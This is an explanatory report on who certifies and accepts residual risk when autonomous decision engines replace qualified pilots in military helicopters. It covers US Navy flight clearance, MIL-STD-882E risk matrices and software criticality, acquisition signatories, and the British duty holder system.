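# Who Accepts the Risk When an Autonomous System Makes a Qualified Pilot's Decisions

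## What does a qualified pilot answer for, and what changes when software decides?

When an aviation authority certifies an aircraft as safe to fly, it assumes that a qualified pilot will be in charge of it. A qualified pilot is someone whom a competent authority has judged fit to command a particular aircraft on a particular task, including when things go wrong. On each flight, one qualified pilot is the pilot in command, who has the final say over the flight and is responsible for its safety. Civil aviation law also recognises this role. A large uncrewed aircraft has an air vehicle operator, who supervises it from a control station and answers for it much as a pilot on board would.

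Some risk remains after an aircraft's designers and operators have put all their chosen safety measures in place. Someone with the authority to do so must decide, in a documented form, to expose people and property to this residual risk, a decision called risk acceptance. With a pilot in charge, whoever signs can count on the pilot to manage part of the risk in flight. They can no longer do so when software takes over the pilot's decisions, and it is not obvious who should then sign. The most detailed work on this problem comes from United States naval aviation, much of it from Donald Costello, a Navy commander who took it up as a doctoral student at the University of Maryland while still serving.

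### Landing on unprepared ground

Costello and Xu (2021) base their study, *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Aerial Vehicles Decision-Making*, on the task of landing a Navy H-60 helicopter away from an aerodrome or helipad. Landing sites range from an open field beside a highway, which is easy, to a gap between city buildings, which is hard. Naval aviators' decisions in such landings had led to several fatal accidents in the preceding fifteen years.

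The Navy teaches its helicopter pilots to check a landing zone using a procedure called SWEEP, which stands for size and slope, wind, elevation, escape route and power. From about 200 feet up, the pilot judges by eye whether the aircraft will fit between the fences and whether the ground is level enough. On a steep slope, one skid or wheel touches first, and the helicopter can pivot around it and roll over. Wind is a bigger problem for helicopters than for aeroplanes. *Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots* (Costello, 2020) puts a helicopter's crosswind limit on landing at perhaps 5 to 10 knots, against 30 or more for a fixed-wing aircraft. Near the ground in a confined space, the wind can also shift in ways that are hard to foresee from above. High ground and hot air both reduce the available power. The pilot also looks for an escape route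 in case a vehicle or an animal enters the zone, and may abandon a low-priority mission if there isn't one. The pilot keeps checking all the way down and is supposed to break off if the landing becomes unsafe.

A decision engine is software that chooses what the aircraft does where a pilot would otherwise choose. The sensors have to measure the landing zone, the slope and the wind, and the program has to turn those measurements into a decision to land or leave. As an example of a simple rule, Costello and Xu suggest aborting and holding at a set point if the zone is no longer clear. They note that the assumptions behind such rules still contain judgment calls, even though the task looks like a decision tree when written out. For example, someone has to decide whether a zone is clear if it has tall grass in it or a child standing at the edge. A pilot settles such questions without noticing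 them. For the decision engine, somebody has to settle them beforehand or trust the software to settle them in the air.

### Two approvals behind one flight

Every military flight depends on an approval of the aircraft and a separate approval of the pilot. Different people give these approvals, based on different evidence.

Naval Air Systems Command (NAVAIR), the Navy's organisation for aircraft engineering and procurement, must issue a flight clearance before naval personnel operate a new airframe, weapon or piece of software. The clearance is a formal airworthiness approval to fly a given configuration within stated limits. Specialists with delegated authority review the evidence in their own technical fields, and flight clearance officials rely on those reviews when they clear the aircraft as a whole. According to Costello and Xu, these officials certify that a qualified pilot who is given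 the aircraft can safely complete its mission. The engineers vouch for the aircraft and assume that someone competent will decide what to do with it.

The pilot's commanding officer is responsible for ensuring that the pilot is competent, and designates the pilot as fully qualified. In doing so, the commanding officer vouches for the pilot's judgment in off-nominal conditions (situations outside the normal or planned course of a flight).

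Costello describes clearing an aircraft for flight as an engineering process for reducing risk, and qualifying a military pilot as largely a trust process. The two overlap somewhat, since an expert's opinion can count as evidence for a flight clearance, and pilots must complete flight hours, pass examinations and meet minimum standards. But engineers clear an aircraft based on a finding about how it behaves in conditions they have considered, while a commanding officer who qualifies a pilot takes a risk on how that person will behave in conditions nobody has foreseen.

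### How a Navy pilot becomes a helicopter aircraft commander

After finishing training on a specific type of helicopter, a Navy pilot joins a fleet squadron for about three years. During that time, the squadron expects the pilot to qualify as a helicopter aircraft commander, who can take charge of the helicopter and its crew.

To qualify as a second pilot, the intermediate step, a candidate must show proficiency in normal and emergency flying (including autorotation, a descent without engine power), navigation and night operations. The candidate must also hold a current instrument rating and pass examinations on subjects from weight and balance to search and rescue. An aircraft commander needs at least 500 flight hours, 150 of them in rotary-wing aircraft, and must complete a further syllabus of training flights, including 17 events and 36 flight hours devoted to landing on unprepared ground.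 A superior may waive the minimums for a candidate of demonstrated ability if the unit's mission requires it, so the Navy evidently uses the hours as a proxy for something it cannot measure directly.

The candidate then faces an oral board. Costello sat in on three, for candidates from two squadrons. A typical board lasted two hours, usually with the squadron's second-in-command as its senior member. Most of the others were department heads who far outranked the candidate, which was deliberate because the board is meant to be stressful. The one junior member asked for facts, such as an oil pressure limit, while the department heads described situations and asked what the candidate would do. One squadron's commanding officer liked to ask about a one-way mission with no guarantee of a safe recovery, a problem with no right answer. If the senior member was confident in the candidate, the board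 recommended the candidate to the commanding officer, who made the final decision.

Costello remarks that any pilot can fly a simple mission that goes to plan, so the commanding officer's approval is a judgement about how the pilot will handle missions that do not. The evidence for that judgement is statistically thin: some dozens of flights, two hours of questions and an impression formed over a couple of years in the same squadron. It is presumably accepted because the commanding officer already knows a great deal about people. Someone who has dealt sensibly with ten surprises will probably deal sensibly with an eleventh, because they use the same general understanding each time. This inference is much less clearly valid for a decision engine, which might pass ten cases and fail an eleventh that looks no different to a human observer. The one experimental system whose flight tests Costello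 analysed, flown in 2017 and 2018, could land itself under controlled conditions but could not complete the task in conditions that its designers had not anticipated.

The squadron leaders Costello interviewed had a similar worry. They thought engineers could program a helicopter to do simple tasks, but doubted it would match a fleet-qualified aircraft commander when plans broke down, and were glad they would not have to certify one. These are the opinions of a handful of officers, formed by 2020 at the latest, but those officers hold the job that the decision engine would put in question.

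### Automation, autonomy and the loop

Autopilots can already take many modern aircraft through nearly a whole flight without a pilot touching the controls. This causes no trouble for either approval because an autopilot is automation. It performs a defined task, such as holding an altitude or flying a published approach, with responses that its designers fixed in advance. Costello and Xu define autonomy, by contrast, as the capacity to respond to situations that nobody programmed or anticipated before the system entered service.

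Costello and Adams (2023) explain the difference in terms of authority. In their account, a human delegates to an autonomous function the authority to work out a new course of action where no plan exists, using what its sensors detect in its surroundings. Their paper, *A Framework for Airworthiness Certification of Autonomous Systems Within United States Naval Aviation*, documents a two-day meeting in June 2021 at which American military and civil airworthiness officials, manufacturers and academics tried to agree on an approach.

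All this work also relies on the distinction between deterministic systems, which always give the same output for the same input, and non-deterministic ones, which may not. Costello and Adams describe automated functions as deterministic and autonomous functions as typically non-deterministic. This distinction is only partly helpful, because a neural network can give exactly the same output every time it receives the same image, yet no engineer could list in advance what it will do over every field the aircraft might encounter. For someone who has to sign a clearance, this unpredictability is a harder problem than non-determinism.

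The position of the human needs its own vocabulary:

- With a human in the loop, a person must act for the system to do its job.
- With a human on the loop, the system can act alone, but a person may guide or override it.
- With a human out of the loop, nobody can intervene.

Writers use these terms more loosely than the definitions suggest. Costello and Xu describe the operators of current uncrewed aircraft as in the loop, whereas Costello and Adams treat the same kind of aircraft as supervised automation, which typically has a human on the loop. Autonomy by itself doesn't put anyone out of the loop, because designers can allow a person to watch an autonomous function and overrule it. Participants in the 2021 meeting set that easier case aside and assumed that nobody would be in or on the loop.

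### Authority, responsibility, accountability and liability

People often use these four words interchangeably, which seldom matters when a pilot is on board. For example, an aircraft commander might choose a field and start down, only for a gust in the last few feet to push the helicopter into a farmer's barn.

Authority is the power to decide. The aircraft commander could choose that field, or break off the approach, without asking anyone. Responsibility is the duty to keep the flight safe. The aircraft commander took it on by signing for the aircraft, and would have had it even if the landing had gone perfectly. Accountability is the duty to answer for the decision and bear its consequences. The aircraft commander has to explain to the commanding officer why that field looked suitable, and may lose the qualification if the explanation is poor. Liability is the legal obligation to pay the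 farmer or undergo punishment. It can fall on someone else, for instance if the government pays for the barn.

When a decision engine is in charge of the same landing, the authority to choose the field passes to software, but accountability for the choice does not. Software cannot lose a command or pay for a damaged barn, so a person or organisation that did not choose the field will have to answer for the choice. Costello and Adams draw on the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapon systems for the principle that a human is ultimately responsible for a system and its behaviour, and that a human is responsible for the decision to delegate authority to it. That principle is hard to dispute, but it leaves open which human is responsible. Costello mentions two possibilities, the service member who uses the system and the individual who certified it, neither of whom was looking at the field.

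### The MQ-8 Fire Scout

The Navy avoided the difficulty with its MQ-8 Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter built by Northrop Grumman, by keeping a person responsible throughout. According to Seapower's *Naval Unmanned Helicopters Get Second Life* (2026), the Navy began disposing of the later version, the MQ-8C, in February 2024, is due to retire the last of them by the end of fiscal year 2026, and has passed four to the Army for use in testing.

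NAVAIR cleared the MQ-8 to fly without a helicopter aircraft commander. An air vehicle operator was ultimately responsible for its safe operation and programmed parts of the mission before take-off. If the radio link failed, the aircraft would fly to a preplanned point and land there. SpaceWar's *Fire Scout UAV Performs Lost Comms Autonomous Recovery And Shutdown* (2003) describes Northrop Grumman's June 2003 test of an early model, in which testers deliberately cut the link and the helicopter returned to a predetermined spot, landed and shut itself down. Although the headline calls this autonomous, it was automation by the definitions above, because a person had chosen the landing point and the aircraft, as Costello and Xu point out, did not evaluate it. The lost-link procedure would not have sent the helicopter elsewhere if a truck had since been parked there.

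The procedure did not always work. On 2 August 2010, operators at Patuxent River, Maryland, lost contact with an MQ-8B about 75 minutes after take-off. The aircraft should have returned to base, but FlightGlobal reported that it veered north-west until its operator switched to another ground control station and recovered control. By then it had flown about 23 miles at 2,000 feet and entered the outer ring of Washington's restricted airspace, though Flying's *Unmanned Navy Copter Goes Rogue in D.C. Airspace* mentions no reported conflicts with crewed aircraft. While the link was down, the operator was still responsible for the flight but had no means of exercising authority over it. The Navy found and corrected a software anomaly that had kept the aircraft from following its programmed behaviour. Engineering approval exists to deal with this kind of failure, and because no one had relied on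 the helicopter for judgment, nobody needed to ask whether its judgment had been poor.

In another accident, the operators made the judgment. On 30 March 2012, an MQ-8B returning to the frigate USS Simpson could not lock on to the automatic system it needed to land on board. NAVAIR's *Navy investigates unmanned helicopter mishaps* reports that after multiple approaches and exhaustive troubleshooting, the operators positioned the aircraft a safe distance from the ship and ended the flight in the sea. They gave up a helicopter rather than endanger a ship and its crew. Before qualifying a pilot, a commanding officer wants to know that the pilot would make that sort of decision in time.

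### When nobody is in or on the loop

If software replaces the operator as well, the commanding officer has nobody to approve. There is no candidate to put before a board, and nobody whose conduct the squadron has watched for two years. The engineering approval does not fill this gap, because it is only an opinion about an aircraft flown by a qualified pilot. A flight clearance official who signed the usual clearance for a decision engine would be certifying that the aircraft is safe with a qualified pilot, although it would not have one. Costello says that the trust now built into certification would be lost, and asks, "Who is responsible if something unexpected happens?"

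One possible solution is to turn the commanding officer's trust into something engineers can check, as Costello and Xu tried to do for the landing task. They interviewed senior naval officers who qualify aircraft commanders, recorded what they expect of a pilot, and used those expectations to derive a set of limits called a clearance envelope. The software may choose its own landing spot within these limits but must revert to predetermined behaviour when it reaches them. Four of the officers then agreed that the resulting protocol was an adequate model of a fully qualified aircraft commander on this mission, provided that its assumptions were valid. That condition matters a good deal because the assumptions now contain the judgment calls.

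The other way is to ask commanding officers to trust the software directly, as they trust a pilot, but the ones Costello spoke to did not want that responsibility. In 2020 the Navy had no approved process for either approach. Costello's main explanation is that no autonomous system had yet matured enough to need certification, so no official had come under pressure to accept the risk.

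## Who formally accepts the residual risk in military aviation?

In the United States, an official in the organisation that buys a military aircraft accepts the residual risk in its design. Neither the commanding officer who qualifies the pilot nor the flight clearance official, whose approval to fly is a separate step, signs for that risk. How senior the signatory must be depends on how severe and how likely an accident could be, which engineers in every service assess using the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* (2012). British forces instead assign the risk to a named commander who runs the flying. Both arrangements developed around aircraft with pilots.

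### From a hazard to a risk level

A hazard is a condition that could lead to an accident, such as a sensor that cannot detect a wire strung across a field. Engineers on the programme look for hazards throughout the design and enter each one in a tracking system. They rate the risk, choose measures to reduce it, check that the measures work and rate the risk again. An official must accept the remaining risk before the aircraft exposes anyone to it. The programme office maintains the record while the aircraft is in service, and if a hazard proves worse than expected, an official must accept the risk again.

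Each rating combines severity and probability. Severity has four categories:

- Catastrophic: death, permanent total disability, or a loss of at least $10 million.
- Critical: permanent partial disability, injuries or illness that may put at least three people in hospital, or a loss of $1 million to $10 million.
- Marginal: an injury or illness that costs at least one working day, or a loss of $100,000 to $1 million.
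- Negligible: a lesser injury or illness, or a loss below $100,000.

Every severity category also includes a degree of environmental damage, and an accident has to meet only one criterion to fall into a category. A Navy H-60 costs well over $10 million, so an accident that destroys one is catastrophic even if nobody is aboard. Removing the crew lowers the severity only if the aircraft is cheap and nobody is underneath it.

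The standard grades probability in words, from frequent down to improbable, with a final level, eliminated, for hazards that no longer exist. An appendix adds numerical bands as guidance. Together with severity, they give the risk level:

| Probability | Numerical band | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 1 in 10 or more | High | High | Serious | Medium |
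| Probable | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 1,000 | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | below 1 in 1,000,000 | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

The remote band covers a thousandfold range, while the two bands above it each cover a tenfold range. The programme can also choose whether the figures count accidents per flight hour, per landing or over the whole life of an aircraft, provided that it documents its definition.

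A catastrophic hazard keeps a risk rating of at least medium unless designers eliminate it, and training and warnings don't count as elimination. If designers can't eliminate a hazard, they should alter the design to reduce the risk or, failing that, add protective devices, then warnings, and finally procedures and training. Programmes should avoid relying on procedures and training alone against catastrophic or critical hazards, and a pilot's judgement is largely a product of training. On a strict reading, a programme should therefore claim little risk reduction when the only safeguard against a hazard is that a good pilot would notice it, even though the approval of the whole aircraft assumes that a good pilot is there.

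### Who signs at each level

MIL-STD-882E leaves the choice of signatory to acquisition policy. The Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), an instruction on the engineering of defence systems, sets the hierarchy:

- The programme manager, who runs the development and purchase of a particular system, accepts low and medium risks.
- An official at the level of programme executive officer, who oversees a group of related programmes, accepts serious risks.
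- The component acquisition executive, who heads acquisition for a whole service, accepts high risks. In the Navy, this is an assistant secretary. The Pentagon's own acquisition executive can also do it.

For serious and high risks, a user representative must formally concur before the official decides. For a test flight, this is the command or agency responsible for the people and equipment at risk. For entry into service, it is a command the Pentagon has formally designated to represent the users. The Department of Defense standard requires the representative to be a peer of the official who accepts the risk, so a programme cannot pair an assistant secretary with a junior officer who would find it hard to object.

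Concurrence gives the people who will fly the aircraft a way to hold up a decision, but acquisition officials formally accept the risk and control the money that could buy a better design. It makes sense to send larger risks to more senior officials, because a programme manager who is late and over budget has a strong incentive to accept a flaw, while an assistant secretary can find more money or cancel the programme. The programme manager can accept medium risks without anyone's formal concurrence, including the risk of a fatal accident if engineers put its chance below one in a million.

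### The rules in 2026

The 2012 standard referred to the Pentagon's main acquisition instruction, 5000.02, for the list of signatories. The Pentagon has since split up that instruction and moved its systems engineering rules to 5000.88. The June 2022 version of the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.02 Operation of the Adaptive Acquisition Framework* (2020) still requires the programme manager to decide, in consultation with the user representative, which safety risks the programme must eliminate or reduce and which it can accept. The *Policies and Guides Change Log* from DAU, the Pentagon's acquisition university, lists a second change to 5000.02 on 8 April 2026 and no major update to 5000.88 since November 2020. The hierarchy therefore still appears to apply, although the official in the middle of it has a new title.

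In November 2025 Pete Hegseth, head of the renamed Department of War, announced that programme executive officers' organisations would become those of portfolio acquisition executives. Lopez (2026) reports in *Acquisition reform means a focus on Warfighter success* that Hegseth said authority would run directly from the programme manager to this executive. The Air Force has since designated one for each of its 17 portfolios, and GovCIO Media's *DOW’s Acquisition Overhaul* lists five new offices in the Navy. Because DoDI 5000.88 assigns the acceptance of serious risks to someone at "program executive officer-level", the new executives presumably take over that responsibility. They can also waive some standards, but not those that statute or safety concerns require, according to Mondaq's *War Secretary Announces Strategy Regarding Defense Acquisition Reform*.

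The safety standard has changed little. The Pentagon issued Change 1 on 27 September 2023, mainly to add protection for civilians. *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023) lists the amendments, which include a new definition of civilian harm and a reference to the whole 5000 series of instructions instead of just 5000.02. None changes the risk matrix or the rules on software.

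In 2021 the Pentagon set up a working group to decide whether to revise *MIL-STD-882E* or replace it. Federal agencies have to consider industry standards before writing their own, so the group began with 31 of them. Hales reports that only one, from the engineering society SAE International, came close enough for a full evaluation. That standard failed partly because it did not require anyone to obtain approval before exposing people to a known hazard. The group then turned to the existing standard, and by October 2024 it had listed 62 gaps, according to DeLuca and Vega (2024). If the group recommends a revision and the Defense Standardization Council approves it, the Air Force will prepare a full revision, *MIL-STD-882F*, in increments.

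The old edition, MIL-STD-882E, is still in use. GlobalSpec's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), a catalogue entry, lists it as active and most current, and the Department of the Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), a safety supplement dated 1 May, still refers to it. A programme that buys a decision engine today will therefore assess it with software rules from 2012.

### How the standard treats software

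Engineers can estimate how often a gearbox will fail from the records of similar gearboxes. They have no such record for a new piece of software, which usually exists for one application only. The Department of Defense standard rules out historical data as a basis for the failure probability of a software function. Instead, engineers start from how severe an accident could be and how much control the software has over the hardware that could cause it. There are five software control categories:

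1. Autonomous software controls potentially dangerous hardware, and nothing else can reliably detect a problem and step in to prevent an accident.
2. Semi-autonomous software also controls such hardware, but leaves time for an independent safety mechanism to intervene. This category includes displays that require an operator to take a set action immediately.
3. Redundant fault-tolerant software issues commands that something or someone else must complete, with several independent safeguards against each hazard.
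4. Influential software gives an operator safety-related information but does not depend on the operator to prevent an accident.
5. Software with no safety impact has no control over such hardware and supplies no safety information.

"Autonomous" here means that nothing can intervene in time, whereas Costello and Xu used it to mean able to respond to situations nobody had anticipated. A crude timer that releases a load and cannot be stopped would therefore be in the top category, while a sophisticated neural network could be one category lower if an independent monitor had time to overrule it.

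The category and the severity together determine a software criticality index, which sets how thoroughly engineers must examine the software. For a catastrophic hazard, autonomous and semi-autonomous software both get index 1, the most demanding. Redundant fault-tolerant software gets index 2, and influential software gets index 3. The indices are less demanding for milder hazards. Software with no safety impact always gets index 5, which requires no safety analysis once engineers have confirmed the classification.

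At index 1, engineers must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety testing. They can skip the code analysis at index 2 and the design analysis as well at index 3, while index 4 requires only safety testing. If an air vehicle operator could override a helicopter's decision engine in time, the engine might be classed as semi-autonomous instead of autonomous. The engineers would still have to do all the work for index 1, because a bad landing can kill people.

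If they leave any of the work required at index 1 undone, the programme must record the software's contribution to the risk as high, even if nobody has found a fault. The contribution is recorded as serious for index 2, medium for index 3 and low for index 4. The programme manager then has to document a choice between paying for the missing work and preparing a formal risk assessment for acceptance. A programme manager cannot accept a high risk, so unless someone finishes the index 1 work, the risk goes to the component acquisition executive for acceptance. Civil certification has no equivalent process for accepting the risk of non-compliant software.

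Neural networks make it unclear what would count as completing the code analysis. A network's code may consist of a few routine operations repeated many times, while its behaviour comes from millions of numbers set during training. A reviewer could read every line and still not know which fields the helicopter would accept for landing. MIL-STD-882E has no rule on whether such a review completes the analysis. A cautious programme office would probably decide that it does not and send the risk upwards. The service's most senior acquisition official would then routinely sign for the risk of learned software.

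### Taking the pilot out of the calculation

Suppose that the Navy fits a decision engine to an H-60 and keeps a pilot on board to overrule it. In tests, the engine chooses a spot where the helicopter would roll over once in every 500 landings. Engineers expect the pilot to catch 99 out of 100 such mistakes. These numbers are invented, but they make the arithmetic easy to follow. The chance of a rollover on any one landing is:

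1/500 × 1/100 = 1/50,000

A rollover is catastrophic, and a probability of 1 in 50,000 is classed as remote, so the risk is serious. An official at programme executive officer level can accept it after the user representative concurs.

If the Navy removes the pilot and changes nothing else, the chance of a rollover rises to 1 in 500, which is classed as occasional. A catastrophic hazard with an occasional probability is a high risk, so the decision to accept it goes to the component acquisition executive. A more senior official decides, even though the software is no worse, because the pilot is no longer there to reduce the risk a hundredfold.

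An appendix to the standard gives another way to reach the same answer. In its example criteria, a software defect is a serious risk if only one independent interlock or human action remains to prevent a catastrophic accident, and a high risk if no interlock remains. If the pilot was the last safeguard, removing the pilot again turns a serious risk into a high one. This method requires no estimate of the pilot's reliability. The figure of 99 in 100 would be very hard to establish, and it depends on the pilot and the software making different mistakes, but in blowing dust a pilot may miss the same ditch that the cameras missed.

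Removing the pilot does not always change who must accept the risk. If the engine made a dangerous choice once in 5,000 landings and the pilot caught nine mistakes in ten, the risk with the pilot would again be 1 in 50,000. Without the pilot it would be 1 in 5,000, which is ten times as high but still counts as remote, so the same official would accept it.

The choice of what to count matters even more. With the pilot on board, a risk of 1 in 50,000 per landing adds up to a 2 per cent chance of at least one rollover over 1,000 landings. If the programme counts accidents over the life of an aircraft, the hazard is already probable and the risk already high. Without the pilot, the chance over 1,000 landings is about 86 per cent. The hazard is then frequent, but the risk is still classed as high because that is the top level. Any sensible executive would refuse to accept an 86 per cent chance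 of a rollover, but the risk level and the required signature would be the same as for 2 per cent.

A programme could also lower the level by dividing up the hazard. The engine's 1 in 500 failures might come in equal shares from steep slopes, hidden wires, soft ground and people walking into the zone. Each hazard would then have a probability of 1 in 2,000, which counts as remote, and the single high risk would become four serious ones. Engineers may have good reason to separate them, since each needs a different remedy. But a decision engine can go wrong in so many situations that somebody ought to add the risks back together before deciding who signs.

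### Accepting the risk of a particular mission

An acquisition official accepts a risk for a particular configuration of hardware and software. Under the Department of Defense standard, a system may need several acceptances during its life, for events such as tests and entry into service. The National Defense Industrial Association's *MIL-STD-882E* (2012), a conference briefing, treats tests, fielding and the period after fielding as separate scenarios. Repeated acceptance could become burdensome for a decision engine that its makers retrain every few months, because each retrained version is a new configuration and may fail in different situations from the old one.

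Even with these signatures in place, the commander must still decide whether a helicopter should fly to a particular field tonight, using a procedure called operational risk management. The Navy sets out this procedure in its OPNAV Instruction 3500.39 series. The commander and crew identify the hazards of the planned mission, assess them, decide what to do, put controls in place and supervise the result. They should accept no unnecessary risk, and should accept a risk only if the benefit outweighs the potential loss, a comparison the programme office cannot make years in advance. A commander may reasonably send a helicopter into a bad landing zone to collect a wounded marine but not to deliver spare parts.

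A commander who accepts the risk of a flight assumes that an official has already accepted the chance of a gearbox failure, and concentrates on the weather, the terrain and the crew. Choosing the crew is often the best risk control available, since the commander can give the hardest landing to the most experienced pilot. A decision engine removes that option, because every helicopter in the squadron has the same software. The commander can still wait for daylight, pick an easier landing zone or send a crewed aircraft.

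A pilot also makes risk decisions after take-off. A helicopter aircraft commander may continue towards a casualty in conditions that would justify turning back with a load of supplies. For software to do the same, someone has to specify in advance how much extra risk is acceptable to reach a casualty. If engineers build in a fixed answer, the acquisition official who accepts the design also accepts a judgement that operational personnel used to make.

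Alternatively, the commander could choose a setting before each flight. This would keep the decision with the person who knows the mission, but only if the commander understands the setting. A naval aviator would understand a maximum slope of eight degrees, but would have little idea what a minimum confidence score of 0.7 means unless tests have shown how often the engine is wrong at that score.

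### The British duty holder

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a maritime patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave examined how the airworthiness system had allowed this to happen. His *Nimrod Review* (2009) concluded that fuel had probably reached a hot air duct, and traced the danger to decades-old design flaws in the aircraft.

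The Ministry of Defence had already paid for a safety case that should have found the problem. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an aircraft is safe to fly. BAE Systems prepared the Nimrod's between 2001 and 2005, with the defence technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser and a ministry team managing the project. Haddon-Cave found serious failings by all three. They had assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for some thirty years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. Responsibility for airworthiness was also spread so widely that it was hard to tell who held it, and the ministry's leaders were preoccupied with cuts and reorganisation.

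The ministry responded in 2010 by creating the Military Aviation Authority, a regulator independent of the people who buy and fly the aircraft. Its rules make named commanders, called aviation duty holders, personally responsible for risk to life. Regulation RA 1020 sets out their roles at three levels. The delivery duty holder typically commands an air station or a force of aircraft. The operating duty holder, one level up, is usually a more senior officer in charge of several such forces, and the senior duty holder, at the top, is normally the head of the service. Duty holders owe a duty of care to the people under their command, passengers and other temporary participants, and members of the public whom the flying might harm.

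RA 1210 requires duty holders to keep the risk tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. A risk is tolerable if it is below an upper limit. For workplaces in general, Britain's Health and Safety Executive suggests a limit of a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year for a worker and 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public. Even below that limit, the duty holder must take any further measure that is reasonably practicable. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal explained that a measure is reasonably practicable unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. A delivery duty holder who cannot meet the standard must refer the risk upwards, and duty holders must stop any flying that does not meet it.

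MIL-STD-882E also aims to reduce risk to the lowest acceptable level within the constraints of cost, schedule and performance, but a British duty holder has to make a harder case for accepting the risk that remains. An American programme manager has the authority to accept a catastrophic hazard once its risk is down to medium, while a British duty holder with the same hazard still has to explain why the next safety measure would cost far too much for what it would achieve.

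This test bears on whether to remove the pilot from the imaginary H-60. Suppose a supervisor with a radio link could catch as many mistakes as the pilot on board. Keeping the supervisor would cost some salaries and equipment, and would cut the chance of a rollover from 1 in 500 to 1 in 50,000. A duty holder would struggle to call that cost grossly disproportionate in peacetime. The answer might be different if an enemy could jam the link, or if putting a crew on board would expose them to gunfire. Removing the pilot puts one fewer life in danger, which the duty holder may weigh against the added risk to people on the ground.

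### Uncrewed aircraft under the British rules

The Military Aviation Authority regulates uncrewed aircraft in its RA 1600 series. Like the civil rules, the series divides them into open, specific and certified categories according to risk. Small aircraft that fly low and within sight need relatively little approval. For some of the riskier flights in the specific category, an accountable person can replace the full chain of duty holders. Large aircraft that fly among other traffic need certification much like that of a crewed aeroplane, and duty holders are responsible for their operation. This group includes the Royal Air Force's Protector, which received its military type certificate in 2025.

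The scheme varies the amount of evidence and the seniority of the person responsible, but someone always holds the post. However, it describes the aircraft as "remotely piloted". Protector can take off and land automatically, but a crew on the ground commands the flight. The duty holder can check that crew's competence, require them to train, and withdraw them from flying if they fall short. If nobody were in or on the loop, the duty holder would still be responsible for the flying but would lose these means of controlling it.

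### What each model gains and loses without a pilot

The American hierarchy has an advantage here because a programme manager cannot quietly accept a high risk. If engineers have been honest about how much they relied on the pilot, removing the pilot raises the risk level and sends the problem to someone who can fund a solution. The user representative can also object before the aircraft flies.

But who accepts the risk depends on a probability that the engineers may not be able to estimate. The standard includes this caveat for software, and the criticality index it uses instead measures how carefully engineers have examined the software. Engineers could complete every task for index 1 and still not know how often a decision engine will misjudge a field. They would then have little evidence for choosing between "remote" and "occasional", the choice that determines who signs.

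Their independence therefore matters more, but current American policy is to bring them closer to the programmes. The Department of War's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy*, published in November 2025, argues that having too many technical warrant holders (engineers with formal authority in their specialities) has in some cases caused delays and cost overruns. It would have programme leaders supervise and rate the technical experts who support them. It also calls for the acquisition system to "accept more risk" and promises to reward managers whose risks succeed.

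There is a case for this, because delay can also kill if troops go without equipment that would have protected them, and an expert outside the programme faces no consequences for saying no. The same strategy would keep programme leaders in post longer, which should make it harder for them to leave a bad decision to a successor. Haddon-Cave nevertheless drew the opposite lesson from the Nimrod and recommended a regulator independent of the people with schedules and budgets to meet. An engineer who depends on a programme leader for a good appraisal is in an awkward position when he or she must tell that leader that the decision engine is a high risk. The case for independence is stronger for software that nobody can yet measure well than for a gearbox with a long record.

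The British duty holder is closer to the flying and has a continuing duty. If a decision engine caused a near miss in the morning, the delivery duty holder could stop the flights that afternoon. An American squadron commander could also refuse to send the helicopter out, but the official who had accepted the design risk would be in another organisation and would probably hear about the near miss later. A duty holder must also consider the total risk to life from an operation, which makes it harder to overlook a danger that has been divided among several hazards.

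Being close to the aircraft does not help a commander understand a neural network, though. The duty holder depends on the manufacturer and the ministry's engineers for evidence about the software, much as the Royal Air Force depended on BAE Systems, QinetiQ and a project team for the Nimrod's safety case. Military postings are short, so a commander may inherit a decision engine that a predecessor accepted and pass it on before anything goes wrong. Unlike an American squadron commander, a British duty holder could not leave the matter to the acquisition side, and would have to accept responsibility for the decision engine or stop it flying.

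## What does a flight clearance official sign for?

A flight clearance official signs for an engineering finding that a particular aircraft configuration can fly safely within written limits. The signature also confirms that someone else, with the necessary authority, has accepted the remaining risk. Writers on autonomous aircraft sometimes treat the two roles as one, which obscures why a decision engine is so awkward for these officials, who must judge the evidence about its risk even though they don't have to accept that risk.

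### From request to signature

NAVAIR's commander is the airworthiness authority for Navy and Marine Corps aircraft. The commander delegates the daily work to the Airworthiness and CYBERSAFE Office, which also handles cyber security. *Susan DeGuzman*, TechConnect's biography of a director of the office, describes her as the delegated certification authority for all these aircraft.

The office works under an instruction, NAVAIRINST 13034.1G. According to a procurement website's summary, HigherGov's *PWS 2.0 mm NAVAIRINST 13034.1G.pdf* (2022), the instruction is dated 1 June 2022 and cancelled both the previous instruction and a process manual. Much of the public detail still comes from that manual, which NAVAIR (2016) wrote to standardise its reviews. NAVAIR's *AIRWorks* (2023), a briefing for units that want to fly drones, quotes the newer instruction and describes the same delegation, so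 the basic arrangement seems not to have changed.

A helicopter, crewed or uncrewed, needs a clearance before its rotors turn. In a large programme, the lead systems engineer, known as the class desk, coordinates the work with the airworthiness office. The programme's engineers first negotiate a written agreement with the specialist reviewers, called technical area experts. It lists the data each expert needs to be confident in the aircraft. Both sides expect to revise it, since nobody knows everything about a new system at the planning stage.

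The experts then review the evidence, which Costello and Xu say can range from a specialist's opinion to a detailed engineering analysis, and is often a set of measurements of how a system performs. A facilitator, usually paid by the programme office, takes a draft clearance through the review. Once the experts have approved their parts, the airworthiness office makes a final check and releases the document. The office can also let agents at test sites release temporary clearances, and it gives more experienced agents more authority. A test clearance may therefore carry the name of an engineer well below the commander.

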